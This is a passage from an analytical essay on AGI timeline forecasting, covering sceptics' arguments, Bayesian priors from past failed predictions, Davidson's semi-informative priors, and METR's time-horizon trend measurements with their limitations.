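Brooks marked which predictions each error distorts. For AGI itself, he chose the first, third, fourth and fifth errors. He left out slow deployment, which makes sense because old factory wiring would delay the use of AGI more than its invention.

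Several of his examples are out of date. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By 2025 he listed programming as one of the most consistently successful uses of language models. Current models can also answer his questions about the Frisbee photo. He described deep learning's breakthrough as an isolated event, with no law for predicting when the next would come. Models have improved steadily across many kinds of task, which is evidence against that description but does not show that the improvement will continue.

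Brooks (2026) gives today's methods more credit in his newest essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published on 8 November. He describes neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful outputs, as having "tremendous success after success", and compares them to steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. More than fifty years later, a far more efficient design could drive factories, and railways and ocean-going ships followed. The steam turbine of 1884 made large-scale electricity generation possible and is still used for it. But steam lost the competition to power cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes and rockets. Brooks concludes that a winning technique works until it doesn't, and that current machine learning may also "run out of steam".

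This argument relies on the record of technology in general. That record gives no reason to expect current methods to stop short of AGI, because people kept finding new uses for steam for almost two centuries before they stopped. Brooks himself says that nobody knows how far the methods can go. His view that new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical matters more for timelines. If he is right and AGI needs a successor to today's methods, it could be a long way off unless that successor is already well advanced. Since he gives no date, almost nothing short of AGI could count against him.

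### One name for many technologies

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the subject of the forecasts, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in a funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, using it to group varied research problems and distinguish them from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products and generate text. She thinks the shared name makes these separate, "purpose-built" systems look like one thing that learns flexibly.

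Her argument is a version of the one from shared causes, in which the cause is a misleading name. A forecaster can answer part of it by defining a target without relying on the name, as Lifland and colleagues do with their superhuman AI researcher. Her claim about separate systems is also less true than it was, and it gets weaker as a single model does more jobs well. A program that predicts protein shapes is still a specialised tool, but one language model can translate, write software and work on mathematics.

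Bender also co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without any grasp of meaning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson greeted the proof with a joke that many readers took literally. The proof refutes anyone who inferred from the word "parrot" that language models could never produce important new mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether Claude grasps meaning.

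### A taller ladder, or the wrong one

Gary Marcus has explicitly drawn the parallel with the 1960s. His slides for a talk, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place* (Marcus), open their history of AI with Minsky's 1967 forecast and the words "In the beginning there was hubris". In them, Marcus also repeats a line he wrote in 2012 that describes the first-step fallacy: deep learning is a better ladder, but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

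Marcus has not withdrawn this claim. In October 2026, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he allowed that a batch of new mathematical results from OpenAI could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or could be a trick that works only where a computer can check the answers. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which did not lead to much else. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also depended on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for it, and nothing similar exists for business or biology.

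The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly fair, because Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, while Claude is a general language model. But Marcus is right that the checking tools are specific to mathematics. Comparable breakthroughs in fields where answers can't be checked automatically would therefore count heavily against his position.

Gary Marcus's more specific claims have fared badly. In a 2025 forum post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd recalls that in 2020 Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 could not solve and concluded that it was time to consider other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

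Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his argument on the data that models learn from rather than on a comparison with the 1960s. The Chinese news site Sina reported his calculation in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (Sina, 2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (word-like pieces of text) at about three bytes each. That makes up to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out so much of the physical world.

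The arithmetic is sound, but the number of bytes a learner receives is a poor measure of how much it learns. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people born blind grow up fully intelligent without it. LeCun's conclusion also applies only to systems trained on text, and developers already train models on images and reward them for completing tasks. A system that had little training beyond text but handled physical problems as well as a person would be evidence against his view.

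If Marcus is right, LeCun has revised his view once, towards scepticism. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus says LeCun was still praising his own company's language models in November 2022 and changed his mind only after ChatGPT appeared. Marcus is not a neutral witness, because he is complaining that LeCun gets credit for criticisms others made first. LeCun has since left Meta to develop "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he raised about $1 billion for them, so he too now has a financial stake in his forecast.

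Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney raise a different obstacle in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from its own work and cannot make itself smarter. This is true of an individual model, but forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research mostly have in mind models that help design and train their successors, which a model with fixed settings can do.

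### Right about direction, wrong about speed

The best-known argument about speed is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the whole building around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where errors are dangerous, as in medicine.

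Much of this concerns the effects of AGI rather than when it will arrive. Simon made a similar distinction in 1960 between machines' technical ability and their effect on jobs. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think AGI itself would be delayed, because AI can learn some skills only through experience in real settings, which limits how fast it can improve. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work, or models that mastered such work without long practice in it, would be evidence against their view.

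The philosopher Dan Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics and broadly agrees with them. His *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026) sets out the view he doubts as three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction has a direction, a speed and a scale, and Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that the speed and scale are wrong.

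He asks sceptics to give up several older positions, including that language models are stochastic parrots or fancy auto-complete, that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", and that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines could never reproduce. He also thinks the recent record of forecasts about AI's abilities favours the optimists over many of their critics. His own doubt begins with the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which he applies to the prediction of the fastest transformation in history. But he does not think any sceptical argument he knows is decisive, so he wants governments and the public to take seriously the possibility that the optimists are right.

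If AI research keeps accelerating, as METR reported it has at Anthropic, that would count against Williams's position. A long stall after AI had taken over most of the research would support it. His position is compatible with some short timelines, since someone could expect AI to match people at essentially all intellectual work by 2035 and still agree with him that superintelligence and a transformed economy will take much longer.

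## How much should past failures count against a new forecast?

Williams's rule about extraordinary claims is about a claim's "prior", which is how likely it seems before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He doesn't say how low the prior should be, and people who cite failed AI forecasts seldom give a figure either. Probability theory can supply rough numbers, but it requires treating the failed forecasts and the failure to build AGI as separate pieces of evidence.

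### Discounting the forecaster's word

Bayes' rule defines how far evidence should change a belief. The new odds of a claim are its earlier odds multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. A well-known researcher then announces a short timeline. If such announcements had a 90% chance of appearing when AGI was near and a 60% chance when it was not, the announcement would multiply the odds by 1.5. The new odds would be 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 60% figure.

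| Chance of the announcement if AGI is near | Chance of it if AGI is not near | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

Simon, Good and Minsky made confident forecasts when AGI was more than half a century away. Their forecasts are evidence about the middle column, so a listener who knows the history should move down the table. But even the bottom row leaves the listener at the 10% they started with. A car alarm that goes off every night doesn't help detect thieves, but it doesn't show that the street is safe either. Short forecasts would count as evidence against AGI only if researchers made them more often when AGI was far off than when it was close. They might, if people close to the goal see the remaining difficulties more clearly, but there is no past case to check.

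According to research reviewed in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), experts do well on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first AGI gets no such feedback, which is also a reason to discount these forecasts, whatever the record of past ones. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions that events can test. A listener can then judge the forecaster's evidence instead of relying on their word.

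### Seventy years without success

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. That failure would count against a new short forecast even if nobody had ever made one before. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates how much it should count. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

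Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events about which we know almost nothing. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. This is far too high for the early years of AGI research, because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson's later *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

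Davidson's solution was to choose a sensible first-year chance, p, and replace the 2 with 1/p:

**chance of success next year = 1/(n + 1/p)**

If p is 1/300, the forecaster begins as if they had already seen 300 imaginary years of research, one of which succeeded. Each real year of failure adds one year to the total. After 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, the total is 370 years with one imaginary success, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%.

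To get the chance over ten years, multiply the yearly chances of failure: 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 369/379, or 97.4%. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore about 3%. Other values of p give very different answers:

| First-year chance, p | Chance of AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | The same, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
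| 1/50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

With p at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the ten-year chance by only about half a percentage point. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seventy years without it. Davidson likewise concluded in 2021 that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. He argued that a forecaster who puts the chance below about 5% must have thought from the outset that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years.

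The choice of p therefore matters most, and Davidson admits that his arguments for it are fairly weak. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms society, how many such technologies people are trying to build at once, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open (each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year). He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

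### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial is crude, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. So Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total research effort to date as one trial. He assumed growth of 4.3% a year for a normal research field and about 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a normal field.

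This adjustment increases both the number of past failures and the number of future chances. The past seventy years count as about 174 normal years, and the next ten count as about 25. With p still at 1/300, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from about 3% to 5%.

He also counted each 1% increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system. The largest in 2020, GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million to train. He assumed that by 2036 computing would be a hundred times cheaper and that the largest training run would cost somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Growth that fast packs many trials into a few years. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021, were:

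| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the methods, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The last column is for people who think the early failures were uninformative. Davidson suggests 2000 as a starting date because computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable around then. If AGI was out of reach on the machines of the 1960s, decades of failure on those machines are weak evidence about the chances of success on much more powerful ones.

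A commenter on the forum post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the approach useless, denying that AI research had a clear-cut "first trial" with any sensible probability. Another, replying to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, objects that the rule treats years as independent, when improving technology should make success more likely over time. Davidson tested the second objection with models in which several steps had to be completed in order. Their yearly probabilities of success started much lower than the simple formula's, but were within a factor of two of them after about fifty years. The results are close partly because these models, like the formula, contain no information about how many steps remain.

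The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to human ability and how fast it is improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI. After the progress of the past five years, the same omission could easily make them too low.

His figures are still useful for working out how much evidence a short timeline needs. To move from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Starting from 5%, the evidence need only be 19 times as likely. These standards are demanding but not absurd. A medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives false alarms in 2.4% of healthy people meets the higher one. The forecasters of the 1960s had a handful of programs that worked in toy domains, which was much weaker evidence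 than that.

### Has AGI always been twenty years away?

The old joke that AGI is always twenty years away implies that forecasters keep postponing the same deadline. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing over non-experts and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the old errors. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

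About a third of the predictions therefore fit the joke, and the rest were scattered, often decades apart. The two broader conclusions have not held up well. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the comparison with non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Good and Brooks appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

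The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an imaginary case. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. So if forecasting habits stay the same, failed predictions should have shorter timelines on average than the whole collection. Similar timelines would suggest that habits had changed.

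A more direct check gives the joke some support. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions, the predicted number of years until AI hardly changed with the date of the prediction (a correlation of 0.13), though most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another. Open Philanthropy (2016), judging a chart by eye, thought the median forecast had moved later by about a year every year, staying 10 to 50 years ahead.

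An honest forecaster can keep moving a predicted date later, so a receding date doesn't prove bad faith. With p at 1/300, Davidson's formula puts even odds of success 299 years away in 1956 and 369 years away in 2026. The forecaster used the same rule both times, and the only new evidence was seventy years without success.

Experts also have not always predicted that human-level AI was near. According to Muehlhauser, few treated it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The collection contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, and he found no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned their field that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter".

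Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts, about 70%, came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people interviewed by one writer, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who share assumptions tend to be wrong together, so their failures provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures would. The same caution applies to agreement today. In the invented example above, ten independent announcements, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a 10% belief to 87%. Ten announcements from people who had all read the same analysis might deserve little more weight than one.

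People who volunteer a date are also unrepresentative of their field. AI Impacts found that public statements tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years, but the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were no more optimistic than those in modern surveys. Past failures should therefore count more against a volunteered forecast than against a survey of the whole field.

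### Failures before a first success

Even an unbroken record of failed predictions is weak evidence about when the failures will end. Suppose that, starting in 1957, somebody had predicted every year that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. By the start of 1997, thirty of those predictions would have expired, all of them wrong. The ten still open would all come true that May. The failed deadlines for a first event always pass before it happens, so a critic who relies only on the record will be most confident just before being proved wrong. But the record would look the same if the event were still three centuries away.

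In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a breakthrough whose date nobody could predict. They took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved. It was then 153 years old, and Laplace's rule would have given it about an 8% chance of being proved within the next fourteen years. Alpöge and Claude proved it in the fourteenth year. The low estimate was reasonable in 2012, but it was based on what mathematicians had achieved without AI.

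## Is extrapolating a measured trend better than what Simon and Minsky did?

Most short timelines rely on the evidence Davidson left out about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Much of that evidence now consists of measurements that Simon and Minsky did not have. Today's evaluators can give the same tasks to models released years apart and plot the scores against time.

A trend line fitted to measured results gives a rate of progress, a margin of error and a forecast that new data could disprove within months. It doesn't explain what drives the progress or how long it will last. It also can't show how far AI is from AGI, because nobody has measured where AGI lies on the same scale.

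Scaling laws are one kind of measured trend. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and its average error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and compute. Each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. If ten times the compute removed a tenth of the error (an invented figure), a hundred times the compute would remove only 19%. Developers can fit the curve to small models and predict the error of a large one before training it. But a scaling law alone doesn't show how low the error must be before a model can repair a program or manage a project.

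### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure is easier to interpret, because its unit is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked in five steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking the shell script out of four files took three seconds, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing financial trades took eight hours. They averaged the times of the successful attempts.
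2. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and scored every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

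The curve in the third step has the formula

**chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If h is 100 minutes and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 20-minute task and a 20% chance on a 500-minute task.

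The time a task takes people was a good predictor of AI success, with the logarithm of that time accounting for about 80% of the variation in success rates. AI usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours. A model with that horizon also does not have even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

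Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate but were four to six times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts this gap into a delay. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is two doublings behind, so AI will take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it four times out of five.

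### A faster trend

Later estimates showed faster growth. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its measurements, with 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These figures are compatible because growth that speeds up partway through has a longer doubling time over the whole period than over its last few years.

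METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasts that assume a doubling time of seven months soon diverge from those that assume 3.6 months. If the horizon starts at five hours, doubling every seven months multiplies it by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year, giving 16 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, giving 50 hours. After two years the horizons are about 54 hours and 500 hours.

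Forecasters who use these measurements can find their mistakes early. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, on 5 March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too low, and guessed over 100 hours instead. Simon and Newell's audience had no agreed way to tell, even years later, whether the ten-year predictions were on course.

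### One scale from many benchmarks

Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is like ranking pupils who sat different but overlapping exams. A good mark on a hard exam should count for more, and each exam's difficulty can be estimated from the pupils' results. A steady rise in the index corresponds roughly to a steady doubling of the time horizon, so an index that rises twice as fast is comparable to a doubling time half as long.

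*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three metrics. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

The index is also the main public evidence for METR's finding about Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They had scores for unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

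The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other choices about the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

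A one-time jump can also look like a steeper slope. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored far above its predecessors. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, considers whether Anthropic trained it with more compute than the company's usual trend, in which case progress might slow again. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Mowshowitz replies that a jump with no lasting speed-up is consistent only with the public models, because the unreleased ones keep improving steeply. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. These analyses make some speed-up likely and a doubling plausible, but they don't establish its exact size.

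The cause of the speed-up is harder for outsiders to check. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can argue about how to fit a trend to the published scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, much as Simon's audience had to rely on his, although METR took no payment from Anthropic and describes its own uncertainty as substantial.

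### Weak points in the measurements

METR's trend line is least reliable at its upper end. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them and estimated the other lengths. If METR had overestimated every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error confined to the longest tasks would change it. For example, if the best horizon appears to rise from one hour to 16 hours in 14 months, it has doubled four times, or once every 3.5 months. If the "16-hour" tasks really take people eight hours, it has doubled only three times, or once every 4.7 months.

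ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in November to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR tended to give harder tasks to more capable people, which would make the long tasks look too short and the growth in horizons too slow.

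The confidence intervals are also very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By Cotra's count, METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left few tasks that could show the limits of its abilities. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with version 1.1.

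For a forecaster, though, the error in the date matters more than the error in hours, and it is smaller than the interval suggests. At a seven-month doubling time, Opus 4.6 would be about eight months behind the central estimate if its true horizon were 5.3 hours, and about 17 months ahead if it were 66 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, those errors would be about four and nine months. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, models on the seven-month trend would reach any given task length less than two years later than predicted.

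Exponential growth has held up across several sets of tasks, but its measured pace depends on the mix of tasks. With the new tasks in version 1.1, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Largely as a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from problems in real software projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on their own tasks. METR has found exponential growth in other fields too, but with very different horizons.

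Forecasters also have to choose a curve. METR compared its exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the good fit can't rule out a later ceiling, and tiny changes in the data would enormously change the predicted height of that ceiling.

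*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. No known measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Whether progress is "exponential" therefore depends on the choice of measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from METR's own data. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

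In version 1.1, an early GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Models crossed the easy stretch between those two releases, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may come from the measurement scale. Growth beyond 30 minutes needs another explanation. Lewis's objection is a good reason not to say that AI's intelligence doubles every few months. It weakens a forecast that AI will complete tasks of a certain length by a certain date less, because that forecast doesn't assume equal steps in ability.

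Finally, trends end, as Brooks's examples of iPods and steam engines illustrate. A close fit to past measurements doesn't show how long the causes of growth will last. The forum user dprkay suggests that reinforcement learning may already use too large a share of training compute for that share to double again, and that AI companies can double their AI spending per researcher only a few more times. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. Extending the line by a year or two assumes that conditions stay roughly as they are, but a ten-year forecast needs a separate argument about money, chips, data and ideas.

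### Extending the curve, and calling a point on it AGI

Someone forecasting AGI from time horizons extends the curve to a future date, then declares that an AI at that point on the curve is AGI. The first step is an empirical prediction, which new measurements can correct. The second is an inside-view judgement about what general intelligence requires, and nothing on the graph can confirm it.

When Simon made his 1960 forecast, he had no measured trend to show how fast AI was improving or how far it had to go. The roboticist Hans Moravec later extrapolated computing power, but a faster machine is not necessarily more capable. METR's measurements are a large improvement for estimating how fast AI is improving. To estimate how far it has to go, a modern forecaster has better systems to study but still has to decide what would be enough for AGI.

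Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and found that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They concluded only that AI could then automate many month-long software tasks, if their results carry over to real work. They did not call this AGI, and someone else might set the threshold for AGI at two weeks or ten years. The table shows when each trend would reach various horizons, starting from five hours in November 2025, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

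| Length of task for one person | Doublings from 5 hours | Date at 7 months' doubling | Date at 3.6 months' doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 4.0 | Early 2028 | Early 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | Late 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 12.0 | Late 2032 | Mid-2029 |

Every date in the table would count as a short timeline. Even on the slower trend, requiring ten years of work instead of two weeks delays the arrival by less than five years. The larger disagreements are about whether the growth will continue and whether any horizon on tasks like METR's would amount to AGI. Taken literally, AGI could do human tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite and an exponential trend would never reach it.

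Cotra suggests that a modest horizon might be enough. Teams routinely divide projects that take months, even though nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI systems that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra doubts this would fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that sense might itself take two months.

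The type of task is a bigger problem for the second step. A ten-year horizon in programming would not show that an AI could run a school or negotiate a treaty. The gap shows even in office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees, and in METR's latest tests models were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement.

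Many forecasters bridge this gap by expecting AI to speed up AI research, which is largely software work, and so gain the abilities it still lacks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out what METR's finding would imply. Progress in AI comes from better methods and more training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double in speed. Cotra allows for other shares and for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, and settles on two to three times.

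Finding better methods also takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, output grows with the square root of each, so without extra computing power, doubling output takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report about 12 times.

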